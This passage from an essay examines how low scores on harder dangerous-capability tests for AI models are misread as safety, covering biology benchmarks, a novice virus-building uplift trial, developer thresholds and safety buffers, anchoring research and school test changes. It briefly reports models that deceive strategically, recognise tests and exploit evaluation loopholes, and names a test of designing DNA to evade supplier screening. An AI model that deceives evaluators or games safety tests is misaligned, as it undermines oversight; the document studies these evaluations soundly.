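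The proposed remedy is to work backwards from a test that would settle the matter. Righetti's example is a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor, and the rest have only the internet. Each gets $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months, and must do everything alone, from buying the equipment to learning the techniques. If people with AI succeeded, Righetti thinks experts and decision-makers might agree that the model was dangerous.

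This would require the developer to decide, before seeing any scores, which result would be alarming, but the decision would still be hard. Righetti asks whether 5% of participants succeeding would be enough to warrant drastic action, or whether it would take 50%, and doesn't answer. OpenAI faced the same difficulty in an earlier study with written tasks. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 from an expert as a sign of increased concern, and its researchers admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary.

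### From knowledge questions to failed experiments

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had one of the earlier knowledge tests, a set of 101 microbiology questions. Models' scores on it rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023, according to figures Righetti cites. AISI then used a more advanced set that people could not easily answer with a search engine. In 2024, models did as well on it as PhD students who spent an hour on each question with full internet access. Models were already good at the harder test when it arrived, so there was no low first score to mistake for safety.

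In 2024, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI for science, published LAB-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether a model can find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Models did much worse than PhD-level researchers on these problems. But the researchers could use tools and the models could not, which partly explains the gap. Righetti noted that models with web search, or with training on similar questions, might do a lot better.

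The gap between models and experts in the summer of 2024 closed in about a year. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models now outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, procedure writing and troubleshooting, citing work from 2025.

Righetti names no real company that reasoned this way about LAB-Bench, and one developer that used the test, Anthropic, came to the opposite conclusion. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes LAB-Bench in a long list of biology evaluations, along with trials in which people planned tasks with and without the model. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that calls for stronger safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards. This also counts against part of Righetti's forecast, because Anthropic accepted some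 of the burden of acting on evidence that was far from decisive, though not the burden of a pause.

### A test that experts fail

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder still. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions about virology laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image. Its makers left out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to the risk but not the ability to carry out an attack.

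Experts average only 22.1% on the VCT, so a model that scored 20% would be close to a human specialist, even though its score would look poor next to a perfect one. A low score on this test therefore can't rule out expert-level help.

Anthropic deals with this by using the experts' average as its mark for "notable" capability. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the model scores 58%. Under the formula used earlier, this puts the model 1.6 points of ability above the average expert, a gap as large as the one between 50% and 83%, even though 58% looks like a middling result with plenty of headroom.

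Even under one name, VCT scores are not always comparable. The developers of Beam ran only the 107 questions that need no image, on which experts scored 21.1%, and they warn readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. Anthropic changed the software it uses to run the VCT in 2026, but it reported two older models on both versions:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
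| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

The change reversed the order of the two models. Anthropic published both columns, so readers can see why it considers differences of this size meaningless.

The Beam developers also report on a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It covers similar skills to the VCT but concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons. Its questions are therefore more relevant to the danger, but not necessarily harder.

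### One low score among several high ones

Anthropic ran two more automated tests of whether Mythos 5.1 could help with known biological weapons. The first was a pair of long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set. In the second, models have to design DNA that would get past the checks suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, while even Anthropic's "low concern" threshold requires meeting them for all ten.

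Anthropic did not present that one in ten as reassuring. It explained that the automatic grading may reject designs that could work and accept some that would not, and it plans to drop the test. Based on all the evidence, it concluded that the model may have crossed the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, which covers help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic was right to give the low scores little weight, because an unreliable grader makes them poor evidence of safety.

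### A trial with 153 novices

All these tests measure what a model can do alone at a computer, but the lower threshold concerns what a person could do with the model's help. Hong and colleagues measured that directly in a trial in the summer of 2025. Righetti is one of the trial's two senior authors, and its design resembles a smaller version of the decisive test in the 2024 essay.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five studied a scientific or technical subject, so they were fairly similar to the people covered by Anthropic's lower threshold. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without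 the classifiers that normally stop dangerous answers, so refusals by those classifiers can't explain the result.

Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers registered this measure before the trial began, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

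| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was not significant. Among all 153 participants, the groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. The p-value for growing cells was 0.059, which means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about 6% of the time. The gap was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others makes the comparison less reliable.

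The confidence interval for the main result is very wide. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6, from 6.6% of novices to about 17%. The interval is so wide because of a floor effect: only nine of 153 people succeeded, which makes a real effect hard to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

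Partial progress gives a little more information, as it did on AISI's cyber ranges. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps the AI group had a higher completion rate. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the probability that AI helps on a typical task was about 86%. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. The pooled analysis suggests that AI gives a modest benefit and that a very large one is unlikely.

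### Why the trial is better evidence than a low benchmark score

A score of 5.2% on a new benchmark would mean very little alone, but the trial lets us compare it with the 6.6% for people who had no AI. Easier tasks would have raised both figures, so readers can't mistake the difficulty of the tasks for a weakness in the models. Hard tasks can still push both scores too low to show a difference, even with a control group. The comparison also answers the question Righetti left open about whether 5% is frightening, which depends on how many people would have succeeded without the model.

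The trial also measures something closer to the harm. Participants used models that had done well on the VCT and on troubleshooting tests, so anyone forecasting novices' performance from those scores would have expected far better results. Hong and colleagues found several reasons for the gap. Models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use for assembling DNA, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

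Some of those reasons may not last. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last two weeks. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the final session, when newer models were available. A large trial will nearly always have tested models that developers have replaced by the time the results come out, which is a serious weakness in Righetti's remedy. Users may also become better at getting help from a model than people with four hours of training, although trial participants who used AI more did not do better.

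The tasks also limit the conclusion. Success was easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing, because the laboratory and materials were already there, the DNA task was simpler than a real one, and nobody had to join the steps into one project. But the participants had at most 156 hours and could not study at home or ask a person for help, and a determined attacker would not face those limits. The trial also tested only novices, so it did not measure how much the same models could help a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

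Claude Opus 4 was among the models for which Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help in 2025. The trial doesn't show that this caution was wrong. Anthropic had to decide before anyone had run such a trial, and even the trial's result, with an interval reaching 2.62, would not have ruled out much.

### Anthropic's verdicts on its newest models

Anthropic has treated each of its leading models in the second half of 2026 as having reached the lower weapons threshold. It calls this a conservative choice, because it finds it hard to be sure whether a model has reached that threshold. It is still an open question whether its models have reached the higher threshold, which is for models that could replace rare specialists in novel weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it judged the model to be below this higher threshold but called that "a much less clear judgment than for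 previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Automated tests no longer support the claim that a model is below the higher threshold. One test involves predicting how unfamiliar RNA sequences will behave and designing better ones. Anthropic had results from 57 people in the American job market for machine-learning biologists, and set its first mark at a score higher than three quarters of them achieved. Mythos 5.1 passed that mark on both parts, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. The model also passed the mark on a second test, on the protein shells of a harmless virus. Anthropic considers both skills necessary but not sufficient for the danger.

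Anthropic handled one change to the RNA test well. Because the original measures no longer clearly separated its recent models, it added two that did. It kept the marks on the original measures, so the new figures could not make a model look further from the threshold.

The verdict on Mythos 5.1 rests mainly on the judgment of people who worked with the model. Biology experts gave its help a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert has yet given any model a 4. They found that it rarely had new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented earlier research. The threshold describes these same abilities, so weaknesses in them are better evidence than a low score on an unrelated hard test. Other results were less reassuring. In an exercise on protecting crops from a disease, graders could not reliably tell specialists'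 plans from those of general biologists when both groups had the model's help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, also places the model at the lower threshold but below the higher one. Anthropic found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement in several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the higher threshold. That threshold, for novel weapons, had also changed that summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the update among the changes to its policy, so comparing this result with verdicts from before the update has the same problem as Google DeepMind's redefined biology alert.

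Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic again judged it below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it, the same complaint Righetti made two years earlier. He doubts that this way of testing will catch a sudden jump in advance.

The results he quotes come closer than any other biology case to the pattern in Righetti's essay. Teams had 16 hours to produce a research plan with the model's help, and no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's case also rested on its findings that the model judged novelty poorly and cited research of only shallow relevance. But while feasibility scores stayed low, the same graders estimated that reproducing the plans without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, nearly double the 8.4 for Opus 5.5, a model only seven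 weeks older.

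## Why do people read a first low score as safety?

The specialists in the cases above mostly avoided simply treating a low score as safety, and Righetti's executive, who did, is fictional. But the executive's relief is plausible, and psychologists have studied three habits of judgment that could produce it. People stay too close to a number they have already seen (anchoring), answer an easier question than the one they were asked (substitution), and struggle to judge a number when they have nothing to compare it with.

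No experiment seems to have tested how people interpret dangerous capability scores, or what they conclude when a harder test replaces an old one. The classic experiments used wheels of fortune, house prices and ice cream, so applying their results to AI tests is an inference. Studies of how people judge AI systems by their performance support only part of that inference.

### Anchoring

In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. The participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

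The anchoring index measures the strength of anchoring by dividing the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors. Here it is 20/55, or 36%. An index of zero would mean that people ignored the anchor, and 100% would mean that their estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

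A reader who tries to correct a score for difficulty starts from 5%, remembers that the test is hard, and decides that the model is somewhat closer to the threshold than it looks. If they behave like the students, they will stop adjusting too soon.

Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, though. Someone who followed the old test saw 88% first, and anchoring on that score should keep them worried. Anchoring better explains the reaction of readers who first learn of the model from the new test, or who have got used to the 5% by the time the next model scores 12%.

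Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain why people misjudge repeated chances. People preferred a bet with a 50% chance of winning to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, replacing the marble each time. The second bet wins 52% of the time. Similarly, a model that completes an attack in 10% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, so a low score per attempt will probably look safer than it is to anyone who doesn't calculate the chance over repeated attempts.

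People tend to overestimate how likely a whole chain of events is. In one experiment, they preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which wins 48% of the time, to a bet that wins 50% of the time. Someone who overestimates how often a reliable model would finish a long chain of steps will read too much into its failures, and may conclude that it is poor at every step.

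### How well does anchoring hold up?

Anchoring is among the most reliable effects in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 well-known experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. In one of them, some people read that Mount Everest is taller than 2,000 feet and others read that it is shorter than 45,500 feet before they all estimated its height. Anchoring appeared on all four questions of this kind, and it was stronger than in the original experiment. But these anchors were true statements, so they gave people a little information, unlike the numbers from the wheel.

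There is less evidence that people are influenced by numbers they merely happen to see. In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but in 2020 Shanks and colleagues ran similar experiments with much larger samples and found almost no effect. So a low score probably influences readers only if it is part of the question they are considering, and a figure elsewhere on the page may have no effect.

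Expertise gives only limited protection against anchoring. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had students and estate agents tour a house and estimate its value, after giving different people different asking prices. Lin's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* reports that 54 students and 47 agents took part, and that the agents averaged nine years' experience. Both groups' valuations followed the asking price. Kahneman later gave the anchoring index as 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, and noted that the agents denied the asking price had influenced them. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found higher figures of 67% for agents and 86% for students.

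Some of the agents' response may have been reasonable, because a seller may know something about the house, which makes an asking price more informative than a wheel of fortune. The effect also seems much weaker in actual sales. Across more than 14,000 house sales, overpricing an average home by 10 to 20% was associated with a sale price only $117 to $163 higher.

### Answering an easier question

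In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Frederick propose that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch. They call this attribute substitution. One of their main examples is an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973 about a fictional graduate student, Tom W.

The participants read a short description of Tom as intelligent, orderly, uncreative and fond of corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Likelihood also depends on how many students each field has, which a third group estimated. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between likelihood and field size was −0.65, so people tended to rate smaller fields as more likely. They apparently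 answered the likelihood question by judging resemblance.

In a dangerous capability test, the hard question is how near the model is to causing harm. Answering it requires the score at the threshold, which developers rarely publish. How high the model scored is a much easier question, because the report gives the answer. If readers answer the easier question instead, their sense of danger will follow the score and hardly respond to the difficulty of the tasks, even when they know the tasks are hard. Similarly, participants in the Tom W. experiment knew that some fields had more students than others but didn't use that knowledge.

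This seems the best of the three explanations, because it accounts for the first impression itself and applies whichever score the reader saw first. But the effect is not inevitable. Gigerenzer and colleagues found in 1988 that people paid more attention to background frequencies when they had drawn the descriptions at random themselves.

### A number with nothing to compare it with

Christopher Hsee asked people in 1996 what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). People who saw only one offered more if it was the one that looked new ($24 against $20). They couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but they could see that a torn cover was bad. Hsee called this *evaluability*. A number has little influence on a judgment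 if people don't know what a good or bad value would be.

A 1998 experiment by Hsee is closer to the problem with headroom. One ice cream vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. People who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the larger and $2.26 for the smaller. People who saw both offered $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller. Without a comparison, people found it hard to judge the amount of ice cream, so they judged how full the cup was.

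A model with the same ability scores lower on a harder test, just as the same serving fills less of a bigger cup. Readers can see how far the score is from the maximum without knowing anything about hacking or biology. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a second replication project, confirmed a related result of Hsee's. People judge the giver of a $45 scarf more generous than the giver of a $55 coat, because $45 is expensive for a scarf and $55 is cheap for a coat.

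A reader who sees an old score of 88% beside a new score of 5% can easily compare the two, but the comparison is wrong because the scores come from different tests. Hsee's participants made better choices when they saw both servings of ice cream, but both servings were measured in ounces. On the virology test where human experts average 22%, the experts' score is a much better comparison than either 100% or the score on an older test.

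### Do people read AI scores this way?

The experiment most relevant to this problem found that people paid surprisingly little attention to an AI system's score. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, helped by a program that was right 87% of the time. They told some participants the true figure and others that the program was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

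People followed the program's advice only slightly less often as the stated accuracy fell. Those who read that the program was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, still followed its advice more often than those who saw no figure. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", trust fell by about 10%, to roughly the level of the group with no figure.

This fits Hsee's idea, since people seem not to have known how to interpret a percentage on its own. But it also casts some doubt on the claim that low scores reassure people. If readers barely react to a low number, a score of 5% may not reassure them much, at least until someone explains it or compares it with a higher one.

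People respond more to errors they see for themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people use a system that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People relied on the system less when they saw more errors.

The best evidence that people take difficulty into account comes from Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), *Human Learning about AI*. They had 911 people predict whether ChatGPT would solve school mathematics problems. For every 10 percentage points by which the human success rate on a problem was lower, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about 3 points. They also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT less when it failed a hard problem than when it failed an easy one, which is the right kind of correction for a harder test.

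But they corrected for how hard the problems were for people, which had no correlation with ChatGPT's results on the 414 problems. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but Irregular's difficulty labels were also a poor guide to GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking results in 2026. If people judge dangerous capability tests in the same way, they will be most reassured when a model fails at something a person would find easy, though this may be weak evidence of the model's other abilities.

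A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux supports the same conclusion. They showed parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers were mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and others were bizarre. Parents rated both kinds as equally useless, but the bizarre ones lowered their expectations of the chatbot 80% more, although the chatbot was generally accurate. For the same reason, a model that breaks into a network and then gets stuck on something silly could seem less dangerous than it is.

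Readers may also take a low score as a sign that an AI system lacks skills the test didn't measure. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), participants saw how a person or a language model had answered some questions, then predicted how that person or model would answer others. More confident predictions about people were more accurate, but the link between confidence and accuracy was less clear for language models.

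### Developers and the safety buffer

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds rely on what the company calls a safety buffer. If a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the danger threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed for a round of tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains how to set the alert. Developers choose a buffer, measured in effective compute or in months, and look for the test result that indicates a model is one buffer away from the threshold. The method therefore depends on converting a score into a distance from the threshold, and developers who mistake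 a low score for safety overestimate that distance.

The invented model has an ability of 2, and the danger threshold is 3. If the developer's models gain half a point of ability a month and it tests them every three months, they gain 1.5 points between tests. The alert must therefore go off 1.5 points below the threshold, at an ability of 1.5. A model with that ability scores 82% on the old test but only 3% on the new one.

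An alert at 3% sounds absurdly cautious, so suppose the developer chooses 20%:

| Months after the switch | Ability of the newest model | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 18% |
| 6 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 6.5 | 82% |
| 12 | 8 | 95% |

The first score sets off no alert, so the developer assumes it is safe for the next three months. But the newest model reaches the danger threshold after two months. In the next round of tests, that model scores 18%, which is half a point above the threshold but still too low to set off the alert.

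Google has some protection against this. It may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if models are improving too fast for the buffer. It also runs extra tests when it detects a significant jump in ability. But a hacking test so hard that successive models all score zero won't reveal fast progress. Google also watches general benchmarks, which may reveal it.

In hacking, the buffer seems to have given plenty of warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert on the old, easier challenges in 2025, and Google DeepMind did not say until autumn 2026 that it could not rule out that a model was approaching the danger threshold. After the alert, Google DeepMind could no longer rely on the buffer for hacking, so it did additional testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once the buffer is gone, developers have to rely more on a low score on a harder test to help show that the model itself is below the danger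 threshold.

Developers also have a reason to want a low score to mean safety. Under Google's policy, a model that reaches none of the listed levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. A model that reaches one needs safeguards, and the company has to judge whether they are good enough. When the evidence is ambiguous, even an honest team that wants to release a model may ask fewer questions about a low score than about a high one. Wanting to be accurate may not prevent this, since paying people for accuracy didn't eliminate anchoring.

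Developers don't always follow the incentive. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical even though this delayed its own product. Google DeepMind says its verdicts include a safety margin for the limits of its tests, and that it adds safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold.

### How long do evaluators expect a test to last?

Evaluators tend to know how hard their tests are, since they built them, but they have trouble predicting how long a low score will last. AISI mistakenly forecast that Zero Energy would last through 2026, and others have made similar mistakes. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Axios, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

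Part of the reason is that scores can rise faster and faster even when ability rises steadily. In the table above, ability rises by the same amount every three months, but the score rises by 13 percentage points in the first three months and 32 in the next three. An evaluator who draws a straight line through the first two scores, 5% and 18%, will expect the score to reach 95% almost a year and a half after the second one. It gets there in nine months. On a test that counts only finished attacks, the rise can be even steeper, so the score may surprise even an evaluator who assumes steady progress in ability.

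Anchoring could make these forecasts worse, because the first low score is the natural starting point for a guess about the next one. Overconfidence is another likely cause of bad forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman describe studies in which people estimated quantities by giving ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but the ranges missed it about 30% of the time. An evaluator who is sure that a test will last between one and three years may be making the same error.

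Forecasters can also overestimate how long any test will stay difficult because they underestimate AI progress, even if they read every score correctly. Progress in 2026 was faster than many forecasters expected. The published forecasts don't separate this cause from misreading low scores.

### Do policymakers make the mistake?

There is little evidence that policymakers have taken a low score on a harder test as reassurance, and the best-known official survey of the field gives them little reason to. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They also note that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make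 biological weapons.

Policymakers are even more likely than evaluators to make this mistake, because they usually see a few results in a summary, without the tasks or the transcripts. *AILuminate* (2025), a paper about a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists things that could go wrong with the benchmark, including that users won't read the disclaimers, won't understand how a chart presents the scores, or will see scores with no indication of their uncertainty. A minister with a one-page briefing is unlikely to interpret the scores any better than those users.

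Governments may be especially tempted to read a low score as safety when they are deciding whether to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. A government that would prefer to wait could use a score of 5% to justify waiting, but it would not have that excuse if the same model had scored 88% on the older test.

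In the United States, some of the evidence may be kept secret. Axios reported in July 2026 that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the abilities of leading models. Secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking, but if the agencies release only their verdicts, most legislators won't be able to find out what a dangerous model would have scored.

### Don't specialists already know this?

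One objection is that anyone who works with these tests knows that scores depend on difficulty. This has some support. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use AI benchmarks, found that practitioners used scores to compare models but did not rely on them for final choices. They ran their own tests or found other evidence because they knew that a benchmark's tasks differed from their intended use.

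Many of the written conclusions in the hacking and biology cases also support the reply. AISI warned readers not to infer too much from a failure on its industrial range. Anthropic gave little weight to a model's failure on nine of ten DNA design tasks, and OpenAI gave its highest hacking rating to a model that had scored 39%.

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro treats low scores on multiple-choice biology questions as only an indirect sign of lower danger, but another of its conclusions depends heavily on low scores. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or at working out and using the details of its own situation. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational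 awareness challenges.

Three months later, according to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three of the situational awareness challenges, which no earlier model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on the others and stayed below the alert threshold. The 2025 conclusion may well have been right about Gemini 3 Pro, since Google DeepMind had separately argued that a model needs both skills to cause severe harm this way. But specialists had used low scores to set aside a worrying finding, and some of those scores were soon out of date.

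Knowing about a bias doesn't reliably remove it. Tversky and Kahneman observed that psychologists often feel confident in their judgments from selection interviews, even when they know the extensive research showing that such interviews predict poorly. They also found that people are more confident when the evidence is consistent, so they feel surer predicting the final average of a student with all Bs than of one with many As and Cs. But evidence is often consistent because it repeats the same information, which makes it less useful.

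Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of the new hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind wrote that these failures "confirm" its verdict. The lack of any successes may have made the failures look more conclusive than they were, although nobody outside the company can tell how much the failures influenced its experts.

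## What happened when schools and psychologists replaced their tests?

Anchoring experiments show how people in a laboratory judge a number, but not how scores and decisions change when an institution replaces a real test. Schools and psychologists have replaced their tests many times, and some kept good records. The people tested changed little between the old test and the new one, so sudden changes in their scores came mostly from the tests.

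### A district that changed its maths test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils, aged eight or nine, in a large, poor American city district. The district published each school's results, so teachers were under pressure to raise them. In 1987 the district switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another.

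The scores are in school years and months. A typical American pupil would score 3.7 at the time of year when the district held its tests. The table gives the result of the median school:

| | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, old test | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987, new test | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990, new test | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990, old test again | 3.83 | about 3.4 |

Maths scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed. Koretz and colleagues give two likely reasons: teachers and pupils didn't know the new test, and its publisher compared pupils with a more recent national sample, which had set a higher standard. The newer sample probably explains only a month or two of the fall, since the old test's results dropped by roughly that much when the researchers converted them to a more recent sample.

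By 1990 maths scores were back above their old level. Anyone who looked only at the new test would have concluded that the district's pupils were learning far more maths than three years earlier. To find out, the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. If pupils knew as much maths as those of 1986, the median school should have scored about 4.25 again, but it scored 3.83. Against the more recent national sample, the figure was 3.7, exactly what the new test had shown in its first year. So pupils scored about the same in 1987 and 1990 on tests that their teachers hadn't prepared them for, and most of the climb in between was probably familiarity with the new test. (In AI testing, a bridge model makes a similar comparison possible.)

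The reading results support this explanation. Scores on the new reading test hardly rose after the first year, and in 1990 the median school did about as well on the old test as on the new one, after the researchers adjusted for the national samples. The average across schools still showed a gap of about three months, so the contrast with maths is not complete.

Pupils might also have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave another group a second version of the new test a few weeks after the official one. The results were within a month of the official scores, so low effort is an unlikely explanation, although practice could have raised the second scores and hidden some of its effect.

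*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that it relies heavily on one quasi-experiment in an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The objection is fair, and the results were preliminary. But a 2016 review by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, *An investigation into the ‘Sawtooth Effect’ in GCSE and AS/A level assessments*, cites a later American study with a similar pattern. Scores rose over the first two years of a new reading test but did not rise on an established national test.

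The district's old maths score was too high, like that of the invented model that had memorised half its test. The first low score on the new test better reflected how much maths the pupils knew, but the drop between 1986 and 1987 did not mean they had lost half a year of maths.

### New York's harder tests

In April 2013, New York State introduced tests based on the Common Core, a set of school standards that many American states had adopted. Ujifusa (2013), in *Tests Aligned to Common Core in New York State Trigger Score Drops*, reported that the share of pupils rated proficient fell from 55.1% to 31.1% in English and from 64.8% to 31% in maths.

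The state had changed both the questions and the meaning of "proficient". According to New York City's *2013 New York State Common Core Test Results* (2013), the earlier tests measured whether pupils were on track to finish high school, not whether they were ready for college. A panel of 95 educators chose the new pass marks in June, two months after pupils sat the tests. The fall in the pass rate is therefore almost no evidence that pupils had learned less.

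In the New York State Education Department's release, *State Education Department Releases Grades 3-8 Assessment Results* (2013), the education commissioner, John King, called the lower scores expected and described them as a new baseline. The superintendent in Yonkers said parents and staff there had heard before the tests that scores would be lower.

The department also kept the new scores from triggering penalties. It added no schools or districts to its intervention lists. It judged teachers by comparing the progress of similar pupils, so about the same proportion of teachers received each rating as the year before. New York City promised that the scores would not affect which pupils moved up a grade, according to Insideschools' *Test results*.

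The press reported both the explanation and the alarm. Thompson (2013), in *Surprise! State says standardized test scores dropped after tougher exams*, put the officials' caution in the opening sentence. WNYC's *Fewer than One Third of New York City Students Pass State Tests* (2013) mentioned the new baseline only after saying that scores had "plummeted". Insideschools ran the headline that 7 in 10 children were below grade level. DNAinfo's *More than half of city kids failed harder state math reading tests* (2013) gives the previous year's pass rates as 46.9% in English and 60% in maths, so by the same reasoning about 5 in 10 of the city's pupils had been below grade level in English that year and 4 in 10 in maths.

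There is less evidence about parents. News 12 Long Island's *State Education Department* reported that some parents had boycotted the exams and complained that children and teachers weren't properly prepared. Objecting to the tests doesn't imply that those parents thought their children had got worse. The president of the state's parent-teacher association warned against reading the drop in scores as a loss of ability.

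City officials also looked for a test that had stayed the same. Make the Road New York's *New tests student scores plummeting* reports that they used a long-running national test. On that test, 22% of the city's pupils were proficient in English in 2003 and 26.5% in 2011. The officials compared these figures with the 26.4% who were proficient on the new state test in 2013, and described the result as a historical gain. The national results do support a gain from 2003 to 2011. But the 2013 figure came from a different test, so the officials were making the kind of comparison the state had just warned against.

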